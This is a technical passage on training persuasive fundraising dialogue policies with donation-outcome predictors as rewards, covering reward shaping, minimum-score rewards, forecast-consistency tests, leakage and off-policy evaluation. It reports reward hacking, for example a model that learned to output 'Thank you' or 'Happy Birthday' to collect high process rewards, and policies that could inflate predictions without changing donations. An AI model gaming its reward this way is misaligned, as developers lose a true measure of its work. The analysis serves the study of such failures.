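With σ = 0.1, the error in the difference between two predictions has a standard deviation of 0.14 if their errors are independent, but 0.06 if the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.8. Positive correlation therefore makes differences more accurate, even though it makes the sum less reliable.

If a good line raises the chance of a donation by only two percentage points, an error of 0.06 is still three times as large as that effect. Assuming errors are independent across dialogues, the training algorithm would need to average about 40 similar exchanges to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. A sudden mistake, such as the misread joke, also produces a large false reward at the turn where it first occurs.

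The predictions at intermediate turns no longer cancel completely if the algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor γ < 1. The prediction at each intermediate turn t then keeps a weight of γ^(t−1)(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the first turn's prediction has a weight of 0.1, so high predictions at intermediate turns again increase the policy's return. Rewarding γf(h_t) − f(h_{t−1}) restores the cancellation.

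The developer must subtract falls in the prediction as well as add rises. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A persuasion policy rewarded only for rises could do something similar by repeatedly raising a doubt and then settling it. If this moved the prediction from 0.5 to 0.3 and back, each round would earn 0.2.

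Even with both details right, the policy still maximises f(h_T) and can learn to exploit its errors, perhaps faster than under an end-only reward.

### Adding the changes to a real outcome

The policy stops depending on f(h_T) if the developer adds the changes to a real reward instead of using them alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They assign a number Φ, called a potential, to each state of the task. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

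γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the real reward. They prove that a policy is optimal with these bonuses exactly when it is optimal without them. This method is called potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues also show that any other kind of bonus may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Any function can serve as the potential, but some make learning faster. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. An outcome predictor is a natural approximation of that value, since it estimates at each point in the conversation how much the user will eventually give.

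For a donation dialogue without discounting, the policy receives f(h_t) − f(h_{t−1}) after each turn and Y − f(h_T) once the donation is recorded. The return is

Y − f(h_0).

Suppose the predicted donation is $0.15 before the first turn and $0.20, $0.30 and $0.50 after turns 1, 2 and 3. The policy's rewards for those turns are $0.05, $0.10 and $0.20. If the user donates nothing, the final reward is −$0.50 and the return is −$0.15. If the user donates $1.00, the final reward is $0.50 and the return is $0.85. The predictor's errors at turns 1 to 3 don't affect either return.

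The last subtraction is essential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the return with bonuses for a task that ends after N steps:

real return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

The starting potential is the same whatever the policy does, but the end potential depends on where the policy ends up. In Grześ's example, the policy can choose between two final states. One has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the totals are 110 and 1,000, so the policy learns to choose the second state and forgo the real reward. Setting the potential of both final states to zero corrects this. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the last bonus, but the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the total and causes the same problem.

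In fundraising, Grześ's second state corresponds to a user who sounds enthusiastic and gives nothing. A ten-turn limit creates many such final states, since any transcript that reaches the limit becomes one, and the predictor scores most of them above zero.

The theorem is hard to apply in practice because training the policy requires Y for every dialogue, and developers usually turn to a predictor because they cannot get Y. If they replace Y with f(h_T), the theorem still holds, but its guarantee applies to the policy that raises f(h_T) the most. The theorem also doesn't guarantee how good a policy is if training stops before it reaches the optimum.

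RUDDER, short for return decomposition for delayed rewards, applies similar arithmetic to games that are scored only at the end. A neural network learns to predict the final score at every step of completed games. The reward for each step is the change in the prediction, and a correction at the end adds the real score minus the final prediction, so the rewards add up to the real score even if the network predicts badly. Unlike a fixed potential, the network keeps learning from new games as the policy changes.

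The ideal version immediately gives each action its whole expected effect on the score. Expected future rewards are then zero, so an action can be judged by averaging its immediate rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simulated time bomb. A program can run away at once for small, certain rewards, or first try to defuse the bomb, which half the time earns a reward of 1,000 at the end. RUDDER learned the better choice significantly faster than every alternative they tested, and its lead grew as the delay increased.

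Results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. RUDDER learned faster than a standard method on 32 of them and ended with a higher score on 29. The clearest gains came in games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce false rewards. A donation dialogue is short, so its length should not be a problem. But the real score is available automatically after every Atari game, whereas a real donation requires a person with money.

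*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) briefly reviews simpler ways to divide up a real outcome. One method spreads the return evenly over all steps. A donation of $0.50 after five turns would give each turn 10 cents. The total would not grow with the number of turns, but the greeting would get as much credit as the request for money. Another method fits a reward for each step so that the total is as close as possible to the real return. Because each dialogue has only one donation, many divisions fit equally well, and the method needs many dialogues to tell them apart.

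### Taking the minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tried replacing the sum with the lowest score. Their process reward model scored each step of a solution to a mathematics problem, and was trained on human judgements of whether individual steps were correct. Adding such scores makes the possible return grow with the number of steps. In their experiments, adding them also taught the language model to write planning steps, which scored highly, without solving the problem.

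Under their rule, each step up to and including the worst one has a return equal to the worst score, and later steps have a return of zero. To implement it, they multiply each score r_i by a weight:

exp(−r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/τ).

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour low scores. As τ approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on the step with the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues set it to 0.1 and left the rest of the training code unchanged.

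Their main starting model averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by step 80. With the minimum score, they report an average of 49.3%, although the five separate results average 48.3%. A model they trained only on whether its final answers were right also averaged 48.3%, but training with the minimum reached a given accuracy in about 30% as many steps.

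Training on the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At around step 270, the process rewards rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The reward model gave these high scores because it scores each step with no information about whether anything will follow. A predictor that scores unfinished dialogues has the same limitation. Its high forecast after a pleasant opening may be accurate if a request for money usually comes next, but the forecast is too high if the policy has stopped making the request.

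Cheng and colleagues also gave the training algorithm the correct answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems. Training then remained stable, and the average score across the five benchmarks rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average of the other four rose by less than one point. With two other starting models, the correct answers added 2 and 3 points to the overall average. The evidence that a few real outcomes stabilise training is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raise accuracy much.

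The minimum suits mathematics because one wrong step can ruin a proof, but a conversation can recover from a bad start. If the predicted chance of a donation rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, the minimum is still 0.2, so the policy is not rewarded for the improvement. The minimum would make more sense for scoring honesty, since one false claim can spoil an otherwise truthful conversation.

Noise also makes the minimum depend on the dialogue's length. Suppose the correct prediction is 0.6 throughout and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 5 predictions then averages 0.48, and the lowest of 12 averages 0.44. The policy would therefore have a small incentive to finish early, though correlated errors would reduce that incentive.

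### Testing whether forecasts move consistently

Developers can check part of a turn-by-turn predictor's behaviour without deciding how to reward it. A correct forecast should not drift in a predictable direction. If the forecaster knows that a user now at 0.5 will probably be at 0.7 after the next turn, the forecast should already be higher than 0.5. Formally,

E[f(h_{t+1}) | h_t] = f(h_t).

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The simplest test is to average the changes at each turn over many dialogues and see whether the average differs from zero.

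That average can miss a predictor that overreacts in both directions. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, give a test that compares how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty it removes. Write f_t for a predicted probability at turn t. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, (f_{t+1} − f_t)², and uncertainty is f_t(1 − f_t), which is largest at one half and zero at 0 and 1. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

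(2f_t − 1)(f_t − f_{t+1}).

The first factor is known at turn t, and the second averages zero if the forecast does not drift. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty for any number of turns.

Take a group of users who start with a 0.5 chance of donating. After one exchange, the forecast correctly rises to 0.8 for half of them and falls to 0.2 for the others. This step has a squared movement of 0.09. The developer then records who donated. A user at 0.8 goes to 1 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2, so the expected squared movement is

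0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

The figure is the same for a user at 0.2. Total expected movement is 0.25, which matches the starting uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5.

Suppose the predictor overreacts to small talk, so that it moves to 0.8 or 0.2 as before, returns to 0.5 after a neutral remark, and then goes back to 0.8 or 0.2. The users and their donations are the same, but the expected movement is now 3 × 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.43, which is 72% more than the uncertainty removed. The average change at each turn is still zero, so the simple test for drift would not detect the overreaction.

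To run the test, a developer subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement at each step, averages the differences and divides the average by its standard error. With enough data, the result should look like a draw from a standard normal distribution. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A dozen dialogues whose predictions start near 0.5 and that end with a recorded decision would usually have that much, though detecting a small inconsistency takes many more.

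Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. An algorithm that predicts the winners of baseball games moved slightly too little, and prices on a large betting market moved about as much as they should have after very rapid changes were removed. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, a 2024 paper, reports other checks of the martingale property on language models that continue sequences of data. In an experiment with normally distributed numbers, there were substantial violations in most cases. Developers who use a language model as the forecaster therefore have good reason to check whether its predictions satisfy the property.

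The test detects unstable errors better than persistent ones, although persistent errors grow faster in a sum. Augenblick and Rabin show that independent noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the excess movement at each step. With σ = 0.1, ten noisy turns add 0.20, nearly as much as the 0.25 of movement expected from a starting forecast of 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive turns, they add only about 0.06. The test also misses any drift that starts from exactly 0.5, because 2f_t − 1 is then zero.

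Predicted amounts need more information than predicted probabilities. A forecast that jumps between 1 cent and 99 cents is suspicious if nobody can give more than a dollar, but it may be reasonable if a few users give thousands. For amounts, expected movement must equal the expected fall in the variance of the donation, so the predictor has to supply a variance as well. A known maximum gives a weaker check. If donations lie between $0 and $2 and the forecast starts at $0.35, the average squared movement per dialogue cannot exceed

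(2 − 0.35) × 0.35 = 0.58 squared dollars.

A consistent forecast can still be wrong. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, a 2026 paper, describes a thought experiment in which a well-calibrated sequence of forecasts for one event is tested against an unrelated event. The test is unlikely to reject the sequence, because each forecast still follows sensibly from the one before. A predictor that returns 0.54 for every user at every turn also passes, because its forecast never moves and never becomes more certain. If 54% of users donate, it still passes when the recorded decisions are added to the test.

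The test is also useful when the policy changes. A predictor fitted to human persuaders may be consistent on their dialogues but drift upwards on those of a trained policy. Rewarding the change in the prediction encourages this drift, because the return is the total change in the prediction over the dialogue. The drift may mean that the new policy is more persuasive than the humans, or that its wording raises the prediction without affecting the decision. Only recorded decisions can distinguish the two. If the developer refits the predictor to the new policy's dialogues and their recorded decisions, the average change should return to zero. The changes remain useful for training, because better-than-average lines still raise the prediction and worse ones lower it.

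### Adding up over many dialogues

A total over dialogues does not count any donation twice, but it can hide large errors. Suppose the prediction for one finished dialogue differs from the recorded donation by b on average, with a standard deviation of s. If the errors are independent across M dialogues, the error in the total has a mean of Mb and a standard deviation of s√M.

Suppose that the average donation is $0.35, the predictor is 2 cents too high on average, and s is $0.50. The errors in the total are then as follows:

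| Dialogues | Actual total | Error from bias | Standard deviation from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $35 | $2 | $5 |
| 10,000 | $3,500 | $200 | $50 |

With 10,000 dialogues, the noise shrinks from 14% of the total to 1.4%, while the bias stays at 6%. A predictor whose error on a single dialogue is typically larger than the average donation therefore produces a total within about 6% of the truth. This close match comes from averaging, so it is little evidence of accuracy for any one user.

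Comparing two policies has the same problem, because the difference between their predicted totals includes M times the difference between their biases. Generating more dialogues reduces the noise but does not remove this term, so the developer becomes more confident in a figure that may be wrong. If the developer also sums over turns, the bias grows to MTb. For 240 dialogues of ten turns each and a bias of 0.05 per turn, the total bias is 120.

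The extreme case is a predictor that has learned nothing except the average. Let Ȳ be the mean recorded donation in a set of M dialogues, and let the predictor return Ȳ for all of them. Its total is M × Ȳ, which is exactly the sum of the recorded donations. Its R² is

1 − Σ(Y_i − Ȳ)² / Σ(Y_i − Ȳ)² = 1 − 1 = 0.

A predictor can do even worse and still match the total. In the next example, ten users give $3.50 between them, and a second predictor assigns the largest donations to people who gave nothing:

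| Users | Actual donation | Constant prediction | Reversed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0 | $0.35 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $0 | $0.35 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $0.50 | $0.35 | $0 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $0.35 | $0 |
| **Total for all ten** | **$3.50** | **$3.50** | **$3.50** |
| **R²** | | **0** | **−2.6** |

A constant predictor can match the whole cumulative curve, not just its endpoint. Its curve is a straight line. If the dialogues are in random order, the actual curve wanders around that line, and the typical gap is widest in the middle, at about s√M / 2. For 1,017 dialogues, as in PersuasionForGood, and s = $0.50, that gap is $8, on a curve that ends at $356. On a printed graph, the two lines would nearly coincide. Zeng and colleagues (2025) nevertheless treat nearly overlapping curves as evidence of a highly accurate predictor.

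A match between the predicted and actual totals is close to automatic on the training data. A model with a freely adjustable constant in its output minimises the squared error only when its errors add up to zero, because otherwise shifting every prediction by the same small amount would improve the fit. Once fully fitted, such a model therefore reproduces the training total whether its R² is 0 or 0.9. A match on held-out data is more informative, because it shows that the average prediction is about right for those people and that policy.

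Developers can make the same plot a stricter test by sorting the dialogues from the highest prediction to the lowest. A useful predictor puts the donors first, so the curve of actual donations rises steeply and then flattens. The first five of the ten users would account for the whole $3.50 with perfect sorting, and for none of it with the reversed predictor. The constant predictor gives every user the same prediction, so it cannot sort them.

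Sorting tests whether the predictor can distinguish users, but comparing policies requires it to distinguish policies. The constant predictor would give the same average for a policy that doubled donations and one that halved them. Testing whether a predictor can distinguish policies requires recorded donations from at least two policies that raise different amounts.

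## Tests on recorded dialogues

Every recorded dialogue comes with the decision that followed it, so a developer can hide the decision, have the predictor estimate it and compare the two. The meaning of a good score depends on what the developer kept out of training. If only the dialogues are new, the score measures how well the predictor works on more of the same data. Holding out users or persuaders tests whether it also works on users or persuaders that were absent from training. A predictor used as a reward has to work on new persuaders, because training keeps changing the policy that does the persuading.

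### Measures of accuracy

Developers commonly use four measures:

| Measure | Question | Score of a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|
| R² | How much of the variation in decisions does the predictor account for? | 0 if the constant is the mean |
| Mean absolute error | How far is a prediction from the decision, on average? | Depends on the data; best for the median |
| Ranking accuracy | How often does a donor get a higher prediction than a non-donor? | 50%, counting ties as half |
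| Calibration | Do people with a prediction of $0.35 give $0.35 on average? | Perfect if the constant is the mean |

The last column matters because a score that looks impressive may be no better than that of a constant prediction. Suppose that 60 of 100 users give nothing and 40 give $1. Always predicting the mean, $0.40, has a mean absolute error of $0.48. Always predicting zero has a lower error, $0.40, although its R² is −0.67 and it identifies none of the donors. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions needs a baseline too. In PersuasionForGood, 54% of persuadees donated, so a predictor that always predicts "yes" is right 54% of the time.

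A predictor can have a low R² even if it estimates every user's chance of donating exactly. Suppose these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The predictions then have a variance of 1/12 and the yes-or-no outcomes have a variance of 1/4, so R² is only 0.33. Nobody knows the highest achievable R² for PersuasionForGood, where a persuadee's finances or second thoughts can change the donation without showing up in the chat.

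### New dialogues: the KDDI predictors

Several published donation predictors come from KDDI Research, the research arm of a Japanese telecommunications company. In *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion*, Zeng and colleagues use BERT, a language model, to turn each utterance into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. An LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order and retains information from earlier items, then uses the embeddings to predict one donation for the finished dialogue. The researchers used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

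They call the predictor "highly accurate" because its cumulative curve nearly overlaps the actual one, but a constant prediction could also produce that overlap. One of their plots covers all of PersuasionForGood, so it must include the training dialogues. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of predictor and again reports totals.

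The group's January 2026 paper gives errors for individual dialogues, but for a different predictor. Zeng and colleagues turn each dialogue into an embedding with a model called Jina and feed it to a small two-layer network. They trained one such network for each of three outcomes and tested them with five-fold cross-validation. This means dividing the dialogues into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test. The results were:

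| Outcome | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | 0.288 | 0.440 | 0.155 |
| Change of mind | 0.546 | 0.741 | 0.063 |
| Agreement | 0.601 | 0.776 | 0.015 |

They also ran permutation tests, which shuffle the outcomes among the dialogues many times to see what R² values would arise by chance. R² was significantly above zero for donation and change of mind, but not for agreement.

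Always predicting the mean would have had a root mean squared error equal to the model's own divided by √(1 − R²). For donations, that is 0.440 / √(1 − 0.155) = 0.479. If the amounts are in dollars, using the whole conversation reduced the typical error from about 48 cents to 44. For agreement, it reduced the error from 0.782 to 0.776.

The agreement result is surprising because a human reader can usually tell whether the persuadee agreed. One possible reason is that compressing a long dialogue into a single embedding loses a short reply such as "sure, a dollar". Another is that there are few refusals to learn from, since 236 persuadees agreed in the 300 dialogues with human annotations. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless give the agreement estimate the same weight in their reward as the donation estimate.

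An R² of 0.155 is compatible with the overlapping curves because the predictors are different and individual errors largely cancel in a total. If the 2026 donation predictor is right on average and its errors are independent, its total over all 1,017 dialogues would typically be off by $14, out of about $356. A predictor that always predicted the true average donation would typically be off by $15. The plot cannot show whether the LSTM is better or worse than the 2026 network at predicting individual donations.

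We also can't compare R² values across these papers, because they treat large donations differently. The causal discovery paper drops dialogues with donations above $20, which removes 20 of the 1,017. The generative framework paper caps donations at $10, and the 2026 paper caps them at $2. If the other donations average $0.35 with a standard deviation of $0.48, the twenty largest would account for nearly 90% of the variance under the $10 cap. R² would then mostly measure whether the predictor can identify those twenty people, who each entered more than ten times their pay.

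### Leakage and new people

Leakage means that the predictor has information during the test that it will not have in use. The most obvious case is a final turn that states the decision. One PersuasionForGood dialogue ends with the persuadee writing "No I won't be contributing today." A predictor used to score finished dialogues can legitimately read that line. But if the predictor will be used to choose the persuader's next line halfway through a dialogue, testing it on finished dialogues overstates its accuracy.

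Some people took part in PersuasionForGood more than once, since its 1,017 two-person dialogues involved only 1,285 people. If a developer assigns dialogues to the training and test sets at random, some people will appear in both. Suppose that 30% of the persuadees in the test set also appear in the training set, and that each always gives the same amount. A predictor that recognises these people by their writing style, predicts their usual donation and predicts the mean for everyone else would have an R² of 0.30 on the test set, but zero on new users. If the same person can appear in more than one of the 2026 folds, the donation predictor's R² of 0.155 could be too high for new users.

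A developer can fix this by splitting the data by person, so that all of a persuadee's dialogues are on the same side. Holding out the persuaders as well wastes much of the data, because every dialogue links two people. If a developer puts 80% of participants in the training group and 20% in the test group, only about 4% of randomly paired dialogues have both participants in the test group, or about 40 dialogues for PersuasionForGood. Another 32% have one participant from each group, and the developer has to discard them.

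Splitting a dialogue into pieces creates a similar problem. In the generative framework paper, Zeng and colleagues also include a model that estimates five personality traits from a single exchange. They report an R² of 0.83 under five-fold cross-validation, which is remarkably high for a few sentences of chat. A persuadee has the same personality scores in every exchange, so if exchanges from one dialogue fell into different folds, the model could score well by identifying the person. Developers who train on partial transcripts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, also have to keep all the pieces of a conversation on the same side of the split.

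### Forecasting from part of a dialogue

To test forecasting, a developer can cut every test dialogue after the first turn, then after the second, and so on, and measure accuracy at each cut. The cuts should be counted from the start of the dialogue. Removing the last two turns is a weaker test, because in a live conversation nobody knows which turns will be the last two. The developer should also use the same dialogues at every cut, since conversations that reach turn 15 may involve more willing users than those that end at turn 6. To show whether the predictor can anticipate a decision, the cut has to come before the persuadee first states it.

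Such a test can also expose a flaw in the predictor. The exact average E[Y | h_t] never becomes less accurate on average as the transcript grows, because extra text can only add information. If measured accuracy clearly falls when later turns are included, the predictor is processing those turns incorrectly.

Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a single R² for each predictor, although their policy receives a reward after every turn. Accuracy on early turns could be much lower than the overall figure, and errors on those turns affect training as much as errors on later ones.

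#### Early reward predictors

Researchers predicted rewards from dialogue text well before they used donations as the target. *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* (Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier systems, most of which predicted whether a dialogue system had completed a task such as finding a restaurant. One used a reward of 20 for success minus the number of turns. Another predicted the quality ratings given by three human judges. For open-ended chat, one model's predicted rewards had a correlation of 0.40 with crowd workers' ratings.

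Cuayáhuitl and colleagues wanted to avoid paying for ratings, so they created labels automatically. They took nearly 19,000 conversations between people and replaced some replies with random ones from other dialogues. Each dialogue's label was the sum of its replies' scores, with +1 for each original reply and −1 for each random one. This gave 149,308 training dialogues and 8,704 test dialogues. The two sets came from separate conversations, so no conversation had versions in both.

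They then varied how much of the conversation the predictor could read, from one sentence to 50. Correlations with the label were weak for one or three sentences and strong for ten or more, with the best result at 25. This supports using long histories for their task, but part of the result is due to how the label is defined. It counts replies across the whole conversation, so one sentence cannot reveal it, while 25 sentences cover most of a typical dialogue in their data. A donor's decision might instead depend on a single exchange. The labels also measure coherence rather than what a user decides.

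#### Where persuasion shows

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, measured accuracy turn by turn. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, in this case those of Llama-3.2-3B. They trained the probes on about 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful dialogues, all written by GPT-4o, and tested them on PersuasionForGood and on DailyPersuasion, a collection of dialogues written by language models.

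In PersuasionForGood, ranking accuracy was highest when the transcript ended at the persuadee's utterance in turn 8, 10 or 12, about halfway through, when persuadees typically say whether they will donate. Accuracy was lower in the opening small talk and fell again when the transcript included the closing turns. In DailyPersuasion, accuracy stayed low until the last one or two turns and then rose sharply. The artificial persuadees usually remained sceptical until the end and then gave in.

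In one unsuccessful conversation, the probe's predicted probability of success dropped when the persuadee refused, then rose as the two people wished each other a good day. A developer who used this probe's last prediction as a reward would partly be rewarding polite goodbyes. A predictor trained on PersuasionForGood itself might learn to ignore them, and a developer could use the truncation test to check whether it had.

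Other probes estimated the persuadee's personality. Estimates of very low agreeableness or very high neuroticism at turns 3 to 5 identified many of the unsuccessful dialogues with few false alarms. This resembles the earlier example of keen and reluctant users, in which a predictor works by detecting unwilling users, whatever the persuader does.

The PersuasionForGood results are less certain because Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write extra unsuccessful dialogues to balance the classes. They tested on 401 dialogues, which they describe as drawn from the annotated part of the dataset. That part has only 300, so at least about 100 of the 169 unsuccessful examples must be artificial. Refusals written by GPT-4.1 may be easier to detect than human ones, especially for a probe trained on text from a related model.

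Second, the labels may reflect what persuadees said they would do rather than whether they donated. Jaipersaud and colleagues describe the labels as donation outcomes and count 232 successes. But 88 of the 300 annotated persuadees agreed to donate and then gave nothing, so at most 212 can have donated. If the labels do record what people said in the chat, it is unsurprising to find a peak at the point where they said it.

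Jaipersaud and colleagues also checked whether the probe depended on the final turn of DailyPersuasion dialogues. Its accuracy was 95% with or without that turn. The precision and recall they report imply that more than nine in ten of these dialogues ended in persuasion. Always answering "persuaded" would have been about as accurate, so these results are weak evidence that the probe can forecast the outcome.

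### New persuaders: the hotel-review game

A game about choosing hotels provides a cleaner test of forecasting. In *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, Apel, Erev and colleagues (2022) paired people online to play ten rounds. In each round, one player, the expert, saw seven reviews of a hotel with their scores and sent the text of one review to the other player, who then chose between the hotel and staying at home. The expert gained whenever the other player chose the hotel, whether or not the hotel was good.

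Apel and colleagues predicted players' choices in the later rounds from their behaviour in the earlier rounds and the review texts. The behavioural record ended before the later choices were made, so it could not reveal them. The best models combined a network that processes the rounds in order with hand-designed features of the reviews, such as which topics they mention.

In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) replaced the human experts with bots, which let them test a predictor on persuaders that were not in its training data. They released the game as a phone app. A hotel counted as good if its seven reviews averaged at least 8 out of 10, and players earned a point for choosing a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. To move on to the next bot, a player had to reach a target of 8 to 10 points, depending on the bot, in a ten-round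 game, and could try again after failing.

#### The bots and the data

Each bot followed a short fixed rule for sending the best, the worst or the most average review. A "greedy" bot always sent the best one. An "honest" bot sent the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. A "backward-looking" bot sent the best review if the player had accepted its previous offer, and an average one otherwise. Shapira and colleagues chose from 1,179 possible rules, using six for training and six quite different ones for testing.

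The training data contain 71,579 decisions by 210 players. The test data contain 15,625 decisions by 35 other players, who faced different bots. At least half of the 245 players were students. All of them had beaten all six of their bots, so the results may not apply to people who would have given up.

Shapira and colleagues compared several models, including an LSTM and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), with a majority rule that predicts whatever most training players did after reading the same review. This baseline is stronger than always predicting the same decision.

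They also created artificial players to add to the training data. A simulated player chooses among three simple rules. It can trust the bot if recent reviews have matched the quality of the hotels, go by a language model's estimate of the review's score, or decide at random. As the game goes on, the simulated player also becomes more likely to make the correct choice outright, which imitates learning from experience. These players faced bots drawn from all 1,179 rules. The percentages of correct predictions on the test data were:

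| Predictor | All decisions | Decisions hard for the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 77.4 | 56.1 |
| LSTM, human data | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| LSTM, human and simulated data | 83.6 | 60.8 |
| Transformer, human data | 82.3 | 53.9 |
| Transformer, human and simulated data | 83.4 | 59.5 |

Shapira and colleagues trained 15 copies of the LSTM from different random starting points and called a decision hard if the copies disagreed about it. Hard decisions made up 15% of the test decisions. Without the simulated data, the LSTM was less accurate on them than the majority rule. The simulated data raised its accuracy on them by 7.1 points, which accounts for roughly the whole one-point gain across all decisions.

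Part of the 7.1-point gain comes from how Shapira and colleagues selected the hard cases. They chose decisions on which copies of one model disagreed, which selects cases where that model does badly. On the decisions that were hard for the LSTM with simulated data, accuracy rose less, from 53.8% to 58.1%. Accuracy on hard decisions also rose for each of the six test bots.

Simulated players helped only when added to human data. An LSTM trained on simulated players alone reached 78.6%, barely above the majority rule. Adding four simulated players per human worked better than adding ten. Without the gradual learning, the simulated data neither helped nor hurt. When Shapira and colleagues added one simulated player per human, they got about 30% of the improvement that doubling the number of human players would have brought.

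#### The cost of a new persuader

To measure how much harder it is to predict players' choices with unseen bots, Shapira and colleagues compared two LSTMs, each trained on 34 players. They trained the first on all but one of the 35 players who had faced the test bots and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each player. Its accuracy was 81.8%. They trained the second on players who had faced the training bots, and its accuracy was 80.2%. Neither model was tested on players from its training data, so the 1.6-point difference mainly reflects the change of bots. Some of it may reflect a change in the players, because the test group joined later.

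More data can outweigh this loss. The LSTM trained on all 210 players who had faced the training bots reached 82.6%, slightly more than the 81.8% it reached when trained on 34 players who had faced the test bots. A developer with a small budget might therefore do better with many dialogues from a similar persuader than with a few dozen from the target persuader.

The loss would probably be larger for a trained fundraising policy. All the bots sent real reviews of the same 1,068 hotels, so the test bots chose different reviews but introduced no new language. The predictor's input also included the player's reactions in earlier rounds, whereas a persuadee donates only once. And nobody had trained the test bots to exploit the predictor, as happens when a policy is trained with the predictor as its reward.

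Accuracy on single decisions also doesn't show whether the predictor can identify which persuader bot gets more acceptances. A developer can check this by comparing the predicted and actual acceptance rates of each bot not seen in training.

### Estimating a new policy's results from old dialogues

Shapira and colleagues test how well decisions can be predicted in games with unseen bots, and call this off-policy evaluation. In reinforcement learning, the term usually means estimating the average outcome a new policy would achieve, using dialogues recorded with a different policy. Several methods do this without assuming that the outcome predictor is right.

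#### Importance weighting

This method gives more weight to recorded dialogues that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Let β(a_t | h_{t−1}) be the probability that the old policy writes a_t, and π(a_t | h_{t−1}) the probability that the new one does. The weight of a dialogue is the product over all its turns of

π(a_t | h_{t−1}) / β(a_t | h_{t−1}).

The estimate for the new policy is the average of w × Y, the weight times the recorded decision. It requires no model of the user, because the probabilities of the user's replies are the same under both policies and cancel.

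Suppose that a one-turn fundraiser used line A 80% of the time and line B 20% of the time, and that 30% of users donated after A and 50% after B. A new policy would reverse the proportions. Dialogues with A then get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and dialogues with B a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated donation rate is

0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.46,

which is exactly what the new policy would achieve if the lines kept their effects.

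Each turn multiplies a dialogue's weight by another factor, so the estimate becomes very noisy as dialogues get longer. For example, if the old policy chose between two lines with equal probability at each of ten turns, and the new policy chooses one of them 80% of the time, each turn multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.4. The average squared weight is 1.36 after one turn and 1.36¹⁰ ≈ 22 after ten. As a rule of thumb, the useful sample size is the number of dialogues divided by the average squared weight, so 1,017 dialogues would give a useful sample size of about 47.

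Best-of-N selection makes this much worse. Suppose a developer has 50,000 seven-turn chats from a language model without a filter and wants to know what a filter that picks the best of 12 candidates would achieve. If no scores tie, the average squared weight is 12²/23 ≈ 6.3 per turn. Using the filter at only one turn leaves the equivalent of about 8,000 chats, which is plenty. Using it at all seven turns raises the average squared weight to about 377,000, which leaves the equivalent of less than one chat.

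PersuasionForGood has a more basic problem, because nobody knows how likely a human persuader was to type a particular sentence. A developer could instead work with categories, such as the 27 persuader strategies in the annotations, and estimate how often humans used each one. But this treats all emotional appeals as equally effective, so the estimate for a policy that writes much better or worse ones than the human persuaders would still reflect the humans' average result.

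#### Doubly robust estimates

An outcome predictor can reduce the noise, and the recorded decisions can correct its errors. For a single turn, let f(x, a) be the predicted outcome if a user in situation x receives line a. The doubly robust estimate is the average over recorded dialogues of

f(x, π) + w × (Y − f(x, a)),

where f(x, π) is the average prediction over the lines that the new policy might write. The first term is the predictor's estimate for the new policy. The second term measures how wrong the predictor was about what actually happened and gives each error its importance weight.

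In the example with lines A and B, suppose that the predictor wrongly expects a 40% donation rate after both. Its own estimate for the new policy is 0.40. The corrections add

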